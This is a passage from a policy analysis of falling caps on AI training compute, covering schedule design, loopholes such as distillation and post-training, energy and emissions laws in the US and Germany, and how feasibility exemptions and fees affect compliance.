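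If lawmakers assume too high a g, they block useful models, but they can correct this by raising the cap. If they assume too low a g, someone may train a model that nobody can recall. People who consider such a model a serious danger should therefore choose a g above the best estimate. Those who doubt the danger will think this blocks useful models for too little benefit.

### Large steps or small ones

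A law has to lower the cap in steps rather than along a smooth curve. With one step a year and g at 6, the effective compute of a run at the cap would rise sixfold between steps. Lawmakers could offset this by setting each cap at the level needed on its last day, but then companies would face the first sixfold cut immediately. Quarterly steps would reduce the rise between steps to a factor of 1.6.

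Small steps are harder to check, though. Outsiders' estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they could not show whether a company had complied with the latest quarterly cut. Large runs can also last longer than a quarter. If a run's start date determines its limit, companies will start as many runs as they can just before each step. If its finishing date determines the limit, a delay could make a run illegal halfway through. Yearly steps avoid some of these problems and suit the time it takes to plan a data centre.

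Fixed dates let companies plan, but they commit everyone to a guess about g. Officials could instead cut the cap whenever evidence shows that methods have improved. They could choose a reference level of ability, find the smallest training run that reached it each year, and lower the cap by the same proportion as that run had shrunk. But this evidence arrives only after someone has trained the more efficient model. Companies would also have a reason to conceal better methods, because revealing them would lower everyone's cap, including their own.

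A sensible compromise would be to publish yearly cuts based on a cautious estimate and let officials revise the later ones. The first cuts would provide better evidence than exists now, especially if companies had to report the training compute of their closed models. A minimum perplexity would avoid estimating g, but it has the measurement problems that Pachocki acknowledged.

### What the cap applies to

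The simplest cap limits the compute used in each training run, and both treaty drafts use this kind. But it does not limit how many runs a company makes. A thousand H100s could complete about a dozen runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and the company could use the results of each to improve the next.

A yearly limit for each developer would cover all those runs and could also cover failed experiments. But companies could divide their work among subsidiaries or partners, so regulators would have to decide which firms to count as one developer.

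A limit on chips is easier to inspect but less precise. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it would slow training without limiting the size of a model, and it would also restrict people who use chips to run existing models or for unrelated scientific work. Scher and colleagues combine a cap on each run with a rule that any concentration of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. This monitoring rule limits what people can do undetected, but doesn't cap the world's total supply of chips.

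### Who gains from the baseline

Both treaty drafts apply the same cap to everyone. Lawmakers could instead give each company its own baseline and require equal percentage cuts, but this would reward companies that grew early. Suppose one company's largest run used 5×10^26 FLOP and a rival's used a tenth of that. If both had to cut by two-thirds a year, the larger company's cap would always be ten times its rival's. After two years, it could still train bigger models than its rival had trained before the limits began.

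Under a common cap of 5×10^26, the rival could immediately increase its training compute tenfold, while the leader could not increase its own. If the cap then fell threefold a year, it would reach the rival's original level after about two years. The leader therefore has reason to prefer individual baselines, and could argue that it has already paid for its data centres. The rival can reply that the limit is meant to reduce danger, not to protect the leader's position.

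The reference date matters almost as much. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives, setting the date six months later would make the baseline 2.2 times as high. At g = 3, undoing that difference would take almost nine extra months of cuts. A reference date before the public announcement would stop companies from raising their baselines on purpose. Averaging several earlier runs would reduce the effect of one unusually large model, though it would be unfair to a company that had made only one.

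### The rush before a cut

An announced cut gives companies a reason to train large models before it takes effect. Suppose a government announces today that a cap of 1.7×10^26 FLOP will apply in a year. With 100,000 H100s, a company could perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP before the deadline, more than seven times the new limit. If later cuts held effective compute constant, as intended, no rival could legally match that run. The schedule would protect the company's lead, and it could keep selling the model.

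A rush would also make the later limits less effective, since other developers could use the large model's outputs to train smaller ones. And a company working to a deadline has less time to investigate worrying results during training.

Nobody has observed such a rush in AI, because no cap has taken effect. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects something similar from governments, which might stockpile chips before a global ban to keep AI capabilities outside the monitoring system.

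Shorter notice would help, because the same 100,000 H100s could perform only about 3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but it would also give other companies less time to adapt. It might be better to freeze the maximum run at its current size on the day of the announcement and start the cuts later. Companies could still rush to do many runs of that size, but none could use the notice period to do a larger one. If each developer had a yearly allowance, officials could also deduct any large run made after the announcement from that developer's allowance for future years.

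### Computation that the cap does not count

A developer can improve a finished model without another large pre-training run. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques often improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. For early reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, the gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to roughly ten times more training compute. At g = 3, one tenfold gain would cancel about two years of cuts to the cap.

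MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on the post-training of older models is meant to prevent this. The limit is strict for the largest models, since fine-tuning with 1% of Grok 4's training compute would use 50 times the limit. But it restricts only compute, so a developer who found a better technique could still improve an old model a great deal without exceeding it.

Reasoning models also do much of their computation when people use them, and none of this counts towards a training cap, though their answers tend to improve the longer they run. The piece in Transformer suggests that regulators could count this computation too, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. It is hard to see what the right unit would be, because a popular chatbot uses a lot of computation to answer millions of harmless questions, while one dangerous project might use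 far less. Barnett thinks that dangerous amounts of reasoning might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If so, officials could examine what people do on those clusters without setting a numerical limit on use.

AI that does research poses a related problem, because it too runs on computation that the cap does not cover. In Tadepalli's model, for AI research to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, AI must take over more research tasks and the computation needed for each task must fall fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, although he warns against reading that as a probability. The model does not include the possibility that a shortage of training compute would slow research, so his results do not establish whether a cap would prevent the acceleration. But if AI did speed up research, g would rise, and a schedule based on past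 progress would lower the cap too slowly. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI should restrain efficiency itself.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may be the hardest loophole to close. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. A saving of that size would cancel about three years of cuts at g = 3, though a small early model is weak evidence about frontier models. Counting the teacher's training compute, which the European Commission leaves out, would close the loophole, but it would also ban any new model trained on the outputs of an older one that exceeded the cap. Because the internet now contains a lot of text written by such older models, developers could break that rule without knowing it. Lawmakers would probably have to limit the rule to deliberate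 distillation.

### Is compute a good enough measure of risk?

The gaps support the common objection that training compute is a poor measure of danger. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested how well compute predicts performance, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the highest-scoring models, compute explained 80–90% of performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which counts against the objection. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the differences, which supports it.

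They also found large differences in compute efficiency within companies. After they allowed for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Two models from the same company could therefore satisfy the same cap with equal amounts of compute and have very different abilities.

The developers with the best models got there mostly by using more compute, which is encouraging for the first step of a cap. But a falling cap would push all new training below the old frontier, where methods and data matter more, so compute would become a worse measure of ability as the cap became stricter. The evidence also ends before most reasoning models appeared, and test scores are only a rough guide to danger.

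*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies instead of individual models. The rules would cover a company if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. Regulators could then examine everything the company does, including how it combines models with other software and whether employees could sabotage its safety systems. The paper argues that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover many ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

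That objection is an argument for raising the threshold over time, whereas MIRI wants a cap that falls. The same progress can justify either, depending on the aim. A threshold for supervising whoever leads the field should rise with the frontier, but a limit meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach has to fall as that ability takes less compute to produce.

Regulating companies would work best while only a few rich ones can build dangerous models. If the compute required fell 16-fold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in two years, and many firms too small to be covered by the rules could afford it. Spending on a model also predicts its performance less well than training compute does, according to the piece in Transformer. Supervising companies also wouldn't address MIRI's worry about models that nobody can control.

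Company rules and a training cap can work together. The rules could cover the experiments, post-training and internal use that the cap misses, and the cap could stop a very large run before anyone has to judge its results.

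## Would cuts in energy use or emissions limit AI training?

Cuts in energy use or emissions would usually not limit AI training. Legislators in the United States and Germany have drafted staged limits for the data centres where companies train AI, but these mostly concern how clean the electricity is and how much energy the building wastes, so a company can often comply without training a smaller model. The drafts are still useful for designing a compute limit because some of them cover operators who cannot meet a step, and Germany's rules for such cases are already law.

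### One training run, two power supplies

At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second from each chip, a run the size of Grok 4's (5×10^26 FLOP) needs about 350 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the electricity comes to:

5×10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 × 3,600) × 1.4 kW ≈ 490 GWh

With 100,000 chips, the run would draw 140 megawatts for nearly five months.

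The emissions depend on how the electricity is generated. This run would produce about 190,000 tonnes of CO2 on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 24,000 tonnes on one that emits 50 grams. The company could therefore meet an eightfold cut in emissions by switching to the cleaner supply, without changing the training. With that supply, it could instead use eight times as much compute and still emit about 190,000 tonnes.

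An absolute cap on emissions would eventually restrict a company that still used some fossil power. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and chips became no more efficient, growth would use up the eightfold gain in about 16 months. But the cap wouldn't limit a company with entirely carbon-free power. A standard for emissions per kilowatt-hour, like those in the two American bills below, doesn't limit total emissions on any grid.

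### The Clean Cloud Act

Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced the *Clean Cloud Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in April 2025. It would cover data centres and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kilowatts of computing equipment. Fewer than a hundred H100s would exceed that threshold, so most covered sites would have nothing to do with frontier training.

The Environmental Protection Agency would measure the average emissions per kilowatt-hour of each regional grid and use them as the baseline for 2026. Every year from 2027 to 2034, the baseline would fall by 11% of its original level, and in 2035 it would drop to zero. Because the yearly cut is a fixed amount, it would remove a growing share of the remaining baseline, from 11% in 2027 to nearly half in 2034.

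Data centres could still exceed the baseline for a fee. It would start at $20 per tonne of excess emissions and rise by $10 a year plus inflation. Utilities would pay it for power from the grid and could recover the money only from the data centres and mines that the bill covers. Operators with their own generators would pay directly. For the 490 GWh run, in a region that starts at 400 grams and gets no cleaner, the fees before inflation would be:

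| Year | Baseline (g/kWh) | Fee with power at 400 g/kWh | Fee with power at 50 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 400 | $0 | $0 |
| 2030 | 224 | $5.1 million | $0 |
| 2034 | 48 | $17 million | $0.1 million |
| 2035 | 0 | $21 million | $2.7 million |

The 2035 fee on the dirtier grid amounts to $44 per megawatt-hour, enough to make a company look for cleaner power. But 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price implied by MIRI's treaty draft. Spread over four years, that comes to roughly $310 million for the duration of the run. The fee would add about 7% to that, which a company trying to build the best model in the world would probably pay.

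The bill is stricter about what counts as clean power. A company with a contract with a wind farm or a dam could count the electricity only if it came from the same region or physically reached the data centre. From 2028, the plant would also have to generate the electricity in the same hour that the data centre used or stored it. In most cases, the plant would have to be new, about to close or producing power that nobody could otherwise use. Without such rules, a data centre could claim the output of an old dam while the dam's previous customers switched to gas. The rules would also make qualifying power harder to find, since a solar farm cannot supply a training run at night without storage.

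The bill has no feasibility exemption. It excuses sites that run on zero-carbon power in every hour, but they would owe no fee anyway. For everyone else, the fee serves the purpose of an exemption, because an operator who cannot comply can pay instead. No official has to decide whether the difficulty is genuine, and the operator still has a reason to fix it. A training cap designed this way would not limit the richest developers, however, because they could pay to exceed it.

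PolicySoup's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, an entry in an online bill tracker, listed the bill as still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and a companion bill in the House was also in committee. The fees were supposed to begin in January 2026, so Congress would have to change the dates before passing the bill. Whitehouse may not have expected quick success, since he called the bill "a marker for where this industry needs to be" in Axios' *Whitehouse sets a marker on data center power spike* (2025).

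### Oregon's bill and its late concessions

A 2021 Oregon law required the state's large private utilities to switch to clean power by 2040. It left out public and cooperative utilities, which InvestigateWest's *Oregon could tighten climate regulations for data centers, cryptocurrency farms* describes as a loophole for data centres. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2816* (2023) was an attempt to close it.

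The bill used a fixed emissions baseline of 428 grams per kilowatt-hour. Large data centres and cryptocurrency operations would have had to get 60% below it by 2027 (171 grams), 80% by 2030 (86 grams), 90% by 2035 (43 grams) and 100% by 2040 (zero). A training run on power at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour would therefore have been legal until 2035.

The penalty was far tougher than the Clean Cloud Act's fee. Officials could have charged $12,000 a day for each megawatt-hour in violation. The run in the example uses about 3,400 megawatt-hours a day. If all of that broke the limit, one day could have cost $40 million, nearly twice the Clean Cloud Act's fee for the whole run in 2035. A company would find cleaner power or train in another state rather than plan to pay that for five months.

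As introduced, the bill had one cost exemption. Operators did not have to comply if doing so would force a consumer-owned utility to buy less of the cheapest electricity from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams. The exemption protected cheap power that local customers already had and did not depend on whether an operator could afford to comply.

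The sponsors then made concessions in an amendment, which Pischke (2023) summarizes in *HB 2816 -3 Staff Measure Summary*. The amendment dropped the 2027 step and the fixed penalty, exempted every site that began operating before 2024, and added a true feasibility exemption. Under that exemption, the state's environmental agency would have to temporarily excuse any operator it found unable to comply because of certain significant constraints or disruptions, and order specific actions to bring that operator into compliance.

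Tying the exemption to a plan was sensible because an operator could not just wait for the exemption to expire. But it would last as long as the operator needed to reach full compliance, so slow progress could justify a longer exemption. The exemption for existing sites was probably more damaging to efforts to restrain large computing projects. Unless officials treated an expansion as a new site, a company could have filled an existing building with new chips and remained exempt.

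Despite the concessions, the bill died in committee when the legislature adjourned on 25 June 2023, according to LegiScan's *OR HB2816*. Nobody applied for the exemption, so Oregon's bill is an example of how to draft one but provides no evidence of how it would have worked.

### Germany's waste-heat exceptions

Germany went further and passed its Energy Efficiency Act in 2023. The government's draft, *Entwurf Energieeffizienzgesetz* (2023), argued that direct duties were needed as well as a carbon price, because the price alone gave many companies too little reason to make the savings that were available to them.

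One duty requires data centres that open from July 2026 to achieve a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 or less. PUE is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so cooling and other overheads may add at most a fifth to the equipment's energy use. If the 490 GWh run took place at a PUE of 1.2, the same run at 1.5 would use about 610 GWh. Meeting the standard would therefore save about 120 GWh without reducing computation. It might also lead to more training, because a site with a fixed power connection could run more chips.

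Another duty is to reuse waste heat, for example by supplying it to a network that heats homes. *Synopse Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), which prints the law beside amendments that the economics ministry drafted in April, lists the required shares. A data centre must plan to reuse 10% of its energy, or 15% if it opens from July 2027 and 20% if it opens from July 2028. It has two years after opening to reach that share as a yearly average. A site that opens in June 2027 keeps the 10% requirement even after newer sites face 20%.

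A data centre operator is exempt from the heat duty if it proves one of three things. The first is that the data centre fell below the required share after opening, because of "later events" and "without fault" on the operator's part. The second is that a nearby municipality or heat-network operator has declared, in an agreement with the data centre operator, a "concrete intention" to build or develop a network that would let the data centre meet the requirement "within ten years". The agreement must include an investment plan, the price of the heat and who pays for the connecting pipe. The third is that the data centre has the necessary equipment ready, but a nearby network operator has not accepted an offer of heat at cost "within six months".

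These are feasibility exemptions, and officials have no discretion over them. If the operator proves the facts, the duty doesn't apply. An official cannot refuse an exemption because the climate target is important, or grant one as a favour to a struggling company. The third exception is particularly well designed. Heat is worthless to a data centre with no customer for it, so the operator must install the equipment and offer a fair price before it can claim that reuse is impossible.

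The April draft would weaken these tests. An agreement with a municipality would no longer need an investment plan or terms for the pipe and the heat price, which would make a vague promise easier to use as an excuse. Operators relying on the third exception would only have to reserve space for the heat equipment, not have it ready. The draft would also add a fourth exception, for data centres with no "technically and economically reasonable" connection to an existing or planned heat network within five kilometres. The operator would prove this with a cost-benefit analysis.

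A company can choose to build on a site that qualifies for an exemption. For this reason, the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, calls the five-kilometre rule a wrong incentive in its *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*. Bitkom, which represents the digital industry, considers the cost-benefit analysis pragmatic in its paper of the same title (2026). Bitkom has a point about sites already under construction, where a pipe may cost more than the heat is worth, but a developer that has not yet bought land can avoid this problem by building near a heat network.

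### How often operators use the exceptions

Nobody appears to have published a count. The best figures come from Germany's first public register of data centres, which the economics ministry released in August 2026. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that about 1,000 data centres had to submit data, but only 319 did so under their own names and 166 anonymously. The sites in the register reuse just under 3% of their energy as heat.

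Nearly all these sites opened before July 2026, so the new duty never applied to them, and its exceptions do not explain why the other 97% goes to waste. The first data centres it does cover have until mid-2028 to reach their 10%, and until then nobody can tell how many will claim that they cannot. Even then, the register would be a poor source for that number, because half the operators ignore it.

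The register shows that the PUE standard is achievable. About a third of the reporting sites already meet future requirements, while another third have a PUE above 1.5. But efficient operators may be more willing to report, so sites overall are probably less efficient than those in the register.

### Changing the schedule before it takes effect

In June 2026, without waiting for evidence about the exceptions, the German cabinet approved a bill to relax the law, described in Solarserver's *Kritik an geplanter Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). New data centres would have four years instead of two to meet the PUE standard, existing ones would face looser limits, and operators would have to reuse heat only where a heat network exists. The bill would also postpone the deadline for 100% renewable electricity from January 2027 to January 2030.

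The renewable deadline was probably not the hardest to meet. Since 2024, operators have had to cover half their consumption with renewable power, but only on paper. According to the netzpolitik.org article, a data centre complies if it buys certificates from Norwegian hydropower, even when its electricity comes from a gas plant. With enough of these certificates, the 490 GWh run would count as fully renewable on any grid in Germany.

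The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, has defended the bill as a way to secure growth and "digital sovereignty", and expects it to save businesses across the economy more than €3 billion. The governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to bring the law back to what European rules require. LobbyControl, a group that monitors lobbying, suspects that industry pressure helped put that promise there, but says Germany keeps no public record of lobby meetings.

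Experts disagreed about the bill at a parliamentary hearing on 5 October 2026, summarised in Deutscher Bundestag's *Unterschiedliche Bewertungen der Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). Günter Eggers of the German Datacenter Association wanted a new way of calculating power usage effectiveness (PUE) and said operators should be responsible only for what they can influence. A half-empty data centre has a worse PUE because much of the cooling still has to run. The ministry's April draft would deal with this by accepting a data centre if its design would reach a PUE of 1.2 with the computers 80% busy. The Öko-Institut wants officials to measure actual operation instead, since a design can assume conditions that never occur.

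Christian Noll, from a business association for energy efficiency, told the hearing that merely announcing weaker rules had led companies to put off investment. His members presumably benefit from strict standards, but his claim is plausible, because a company that expects a deadline to move has good reason to wait, and a company that prepares early spends money that its rivals save. The Bundestag was expected to pass the bill in November.

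The change would harm the environment, though how much is uncertain. A study by AlgorithmWatch, the Umweltinstitut München and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research estimates that it would add about 9 TWh of electricity use in 2045, when German data centres may use 80 TWh in total. Two of the three organisations campaign against the bill, and a forecast that far ahead depends heavily on how fast the industry grows. Neither version of the law would cap that growth.

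### When energy rules would restrict training

Energy rules would restrict training if clean power were scarce and companies could not pay or buy certificates to avoid the requirement. Suppose a law required clean power in every hour, with Oregon's original penalty, and a company could find only 20 megawatts of it. The 490 GWh run would then take 2.8 years instead of five months, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. The rule's strictness would depend on the weather, the local grid and other customers' demand, which have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

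An absolute cap on electricity would be more predictable. A company limited to 490 GWh a year could do one run of this size and nothing else. But data centres also run finished models for customers, so the company could cut that service to free up power for training. An energy cap, like a spending limit, would also have to fall faster than a cap on FLOP, because chips become more efficient.

Governments can also refuse permission for new sites or grid connections. The 140 megawatts in the example equal about 7% of the computing power now installed in German data centres, so a grid operator would notice the request. According to *EU-Rechenzentren* (2026), an article on a German investor site, the grids in Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt are already at capacity. Denmark plans to give households, hospitals and car chargers priority over large data centres when it allocates connections. Restrictions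 like these slow the growth of computing in one place, but they don't affect existing chips, which a company can switch from serving customers to training.

Training is also easy to move. Chatbot users want quick replies, which favours nearby data centres, but training can take place wherever there is power. If Denmark or Frankfurt turns a project away, the developer can look for a country with spare capacity, and many governments want the investment. Germany aims to quadruple its computing power for AI by 2030. The European Commission proposed in June 2026 that every member state create at least one zone where data-centre permits take no more than twelve months. Local refusals would therefore reduce training worldwide only if most countries with enough power and chips also turned projects away.

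## What is a feasibility exemption, and can it help compliance?

A feasibility exemption excuses companies or countries that find a limit impossible or too expensive to meet. It can help compliance if it persuades them to accept a stricter limit than they otherwise would. But if an exemption is cheaper than preparing to comply, few will prepare, and at the deadline the rest can truthfully say they can't meet the limit.

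### What "feasible" means

A company that calls a limit infeasible may mean that no known method would meet it, that meeting it would bankrupt the company, or that the company could afford to meet it but the benefit would be too small to justify the cost. If a law uses "infeasible" without defining it, judges have to decide which of these meanings applies.

The leading American decision on the meaning of "feasible" is the Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc., et al. v. Donovan* (1981), which concerned cotton dust, a cause of the lung disease byssinosis. By estimates at the time, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had the most disabling form of the disease. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust and gave mills four years to comply. The law required OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent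 feasible". The cotton industry argued that OSHA also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

The industry lost five to three in the Supreme Court, which read "feasible" as "capable of being done". Congress had already put workers' health above everything except what made protection unachievable, so OSHA could not strike a different balance. If a comparison of costs and benefits pointed to a limit of 1,000 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, but mills were capable of reaching 500, the law would require 500.

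OSHA considered both technology and cost when it set the limits. It rejected a union's request for 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technology, and chose 200 for yarn-making. It allowed 750 for weaving, partly because engineering controls there might not work "even with massive expenditures".

It judged whether the industry as a whole could afford the rule, so one firm's bankruptcy did not make the rule infeasible. It accepted that some marginal firms might close, but concluded that the industry could bear the estimated cost of $656.5 million. A research institute had found that even a stricter version costing $2.7 billion would not seriously threaten the cotton textile industry. The justices left open whether a rule could still be feasible if it threatened the long-term profitability of the entire industry.

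The Supreme Court has noted that when Congress wants officials to weigh costs against benefits, it writes this into the law. A 1978 statute on offshore drilling, for example, requires the safest technology that is "economically feasible", unless the extra benefit is clearly too small to justify the extra cost. An operator can therefore object that the technology is unaffordable or that its extra benefit is not worth the money.

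The water pollution law of 1972 treated cost differently at different stages. Officials had to compare the total cost of an earlier set of limits with the reduction in pollution, but for the limits due in 1987 they had to consider the cost and did not have to make that comparison. Lawmakers could similarly accept complaints about disproportionate cost only against the early steps of a staged compute limit.

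Unless a law defines "feasible" precisely, the word can support opposite rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA's penalties, had for years taken "economically feasible" to require weighing all relevant costs and benefits. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it acknowledged that the Supreme Court had since ruled this out. The problem would be acute for a compute law, because a developer can nearly always obey a training cap by training a smaller model, so most claims of infeasibility would be about cost.

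### The parts of an exemption clause

OSHA has a procedure, the temporary variance, for employers who cannot meet a new standard in time. It is a useful model because it answers most of the questions that someone drafting an exemption has to settle. The U.S. Code contains the basic conditions, and OSHA explains them in its guidance:

| Question | Answer for a temporary variance |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Labor, through OSHA |
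| What must the employer prove? | That it cannot comply by the deadline because staff, materials or equipment are unavailable, or because construction will take too long |
| Is inability to pay a valid reason? | No |
| How long does the variance last? | One year at most, with no more than two renewals |
| Is there a ceiling on the total? | No |
| Who must hear about it? | Employees, who may take part in the process |
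| What does the employer owe in return? | All available steps to protect workers, and compliance as quickly as possible |

OSHA does not give an employer extra time to comply because it is short of money. It considers cost when it sets a standard, but at that stage it asks whether the industry can pay, not whether each employer can. A firm that received extra time for lack of money would gain an advantage over rivals that had already paid. A Senate report quoted in the cotton case warned that many employers, particularly small ones, could not invest in safety and survive unless their competitors had to do the same. OSHA also refuses permanent variances to employers who say they cannot afford to comply.

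The burden of proof matters because a company knows its own costs far better than any official does. In the cotton case, two estimates of the cost of dust controls for textile mills, based on somewhat different limits, were $543 million and $1.1 billion. OSHA thought both were too high. An industry expert who had produced the lower estimate would not reveal his data and told a hearing, "You can only take my word for the figures." Justice Stewart dissented because OSHA had no study of what the final rule would cost. If OSHA could not settle the cost with 105,000 pages of evidence, an official with one company's application and a few weeks to decide is unlikely to do better.

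There is also reason to be sceptical of companies' claims. A study of car regulation published by the California Air Resources Board found that carmakers typically objected that new rules were too expensive or technically infeasible. In most cases, officials phased in the final rules or the effect on the cost of cars proved modest. The carmakers were not necessarily wrong, since the phase-in may have kept costs down.

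A drafter can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the exemption depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a company ordered equipment in March, rather than on whether it could have afforded to order more. Germany's waste-heat law does this when it requires a data centre to show that a heat network has not accepted its offer. OSHA requires applicants to list the steps they have taken and will take, with specific dates where appropriate.

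A ceiling on the total amount exempted would prevent many individually reasonable exemptions from undermining the limit together. OSHA's procedure has no such ceiling, and it lets a whole group of employers apply together. That makes sense if one late supplier has delayed them all, but it could also excuse an industry that did nothing. A cap on individual training runs would also need a ceiling on the size of each exempt run, because a single run a hundred times above the cap would defeat its purpose, even if ten runs slightly above it might do little harm.

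Publishing exemption applications helps officials check whether they are true. A rival that already meets the limit has both the knowledge and the motive to contradict a company that says meeting it is impossible. Publication is hardest when a government wants the exemption for itself. OSHA can exempt employers from its rules entirely to avoid serious harm to national defence, but it requires them to notify workers and offer a public hearing if the exemption lasts more than six months. A government that wanted to exempt military models from a training cap would probably resist a similar rule.

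### Exemptions, carve-outs, extensions and fees

OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a variance is not an exemption, except in national defence cases, because the employer must still meet specified conditions. The distinction is useful because laws can soften a limit in several ways, with different effects.

With a discretionary exemption, officials grant or refuse each request. An example is the yearly exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Officials can respond to unforeseen problems, but nobody knows how large the concession will be until they decide, and every applicant has a reason to lobby them.

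A carve-out leaves a category of activity outside the limit from the start. Oregon's proposed exemption for data centres that opened before 2024 would have been one. Everybody knows the rule in advance, and companies cannot influence it by lobbying an official later. But they can move their activity into the exempt category, which stays legal until the law is amended.

An extension postpones the deadline but keeps the limit. The temporary variance counts as an extension as long as officials enforce its three-year maximum, because an extension they can renew forever is effectively an exemption.

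A company can also pay a fee instead of complying, as under the Clean Cloud Act. Officials then know the price of exceeding the limit but not how many companies will pay it.

### How the hope of an exemption weakens a limit

Suppose a law requires each firm in an industry to invest 40 before a deadline, in any unit of money. The government will close a firm that misses the deadline, which would cost the firm 100. If the firm believes that the government will carry out this threat with probability p, holding back has an expected cost of 100p. The firm invests only if:

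100p > 40, so p > 0.4

An exemption reduces p. If the firm sees more than a 60% chance that officials will excuse it, it saves its money.

The probability of closure also depends on what other firms do. Suppose there are ten firms and the government could bear to lose at most three. A firm that holds back alone is certain to be closed, so it invests. But if all ten hold back and the government closes three at random, each faces a risk of only 0.3 and has no reason to invest. The incentive to invest disappears when the number of firms holding back rises from seven to eight, which lowers the risk to each from about 0.43 to 0.375. A firm should therefore invest unless it expects at least seven of the other nine to hold back.

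A government would find it hard to justify closing three firms and sparing seven that had behaved in the same way, so it would probably close none. The firms could reach this outcome without a secret agreement if each believed that none of the others was preparing. That belief could form easily among frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and they watch each other closely.

A fee of 60 restores the incentive if the government is certain to collect it. Investing costs 40, so each firm does better by complying, whatever the others do. The government can charge all ten firms without closing any of them. The fee is much smaller than the cost of closure, but it has more effect because firms expect to be charged. It stops working if the chance of paying it falls below two-thirds. Companies that lobby against closures may lobby against fees too.

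Time limits work in a similar way. A firm that receives a one-year extension and then has to comply only postpones its investment of 40, which saves it about 4 at an interest rate of 10%. A three-year extension, the maximum for a temporary variance, would save about 10, and one that never ended would save the full 40. Officials could remove the remaining advantage by requiring interim measures that cost at least as much as the delay saves, so that only firms that needed more time would have a reason to ask for it.

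Economists developed models of this kind to explain disputes over American car standards in the 1970s. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) studied an industry whose companies jointly choose how much effort to put into research. According to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), the industry will invest too little if the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could achieve. This ignorance matters because the regulator cannot tell whether disappointing results mean that the task was difficult or that the companies did not try.

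Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, asked how a government could enforce a standard under these conditions. In his model, a firm can make improvements before the government decides whether to relax the standard. After the decision, the firm must make any further improvements the standard still requires. The regulatory agency always wants to enforce the original standard, because the legislators who control its budget do. The president prefers to grant relief when enforcement has become too expensive, but may be too weak to overrule the agency.

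The firm has to guess whether the president is strong enough. Let p now be the probability that he is, and let a and b represent the costs of early and late improvements. Kleit's game has two rounds. In the last one, the firm makes only a fraction k of the early improvements that would be best for society:

k = (1 − p)(a + b) ÷ (a + (1 − p)b)

If early and late improvements are equally costly, a 50% chance of relief cuts early improvement by a third. If relief is certain, the firm makes no early improvements.

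A strong president has a reason to refuse relief in the first round, because granting it would reveal his strength and the firm would then make no early effort in the second. He refuses if the firm has almost complied, since the immediate saving is too small to justify this, but grants relief if the firm is far behind and the saving is larger. The firm gains nothing by narrowly missing the standard, so it either complies in full or falls so far behind that a strong president would be sure to help.

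Kleit calculated the highest probability of a strong president at which the firm would still comply. When early and late improvements cost the same and the president gave the next round almost as much weight as the present one, it was about 0.55. When late improvements cost six times as much, it fell to 0.43. Higher costs for late improvements give the firm more reason to comply, but they also make enforcement more painful for society. If the president gave the next round only a fifth of the weight, perhaps because an election was near, the probability fell to 0.2 with equal costs.

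These numbers depend on cost functions that Kleit chose for convenience, so a lawmaker cannot use them to judge how often relief is safe. His more useful prediction is that companies seeking relief will be far from the target. The timing of applications also matters. Carmakers petitioned for weaker fuel-economy standards in 1984 and 1985, and the government agreed only when the model years began. By then, it was too late to design more efficient cars, and enforcement would have forced carmakers to restrict which models they sold. An earlier application deadline would have given the government time to refuse.

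The model also suggests that the power to grant exemptions should belong to an agency that has something to lose by using it. Kleit concludes that a government may need to be less "reasonable" to make its threats believable. But an unreasonable agency will also refuse firms with a genuine problem.

Competition can reverse the incentive to hold back on innovation. Whirlpool, an appliance maker, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy standards that would be harder for its rivals to meet. In Puller's model, a firm that can comply cheaply wants a tougher rule, and the chance to influence the rule gives it another reason to innovate. A regulator who is free to change the standard may therefore get more clean technology than one who must keep it fixed.

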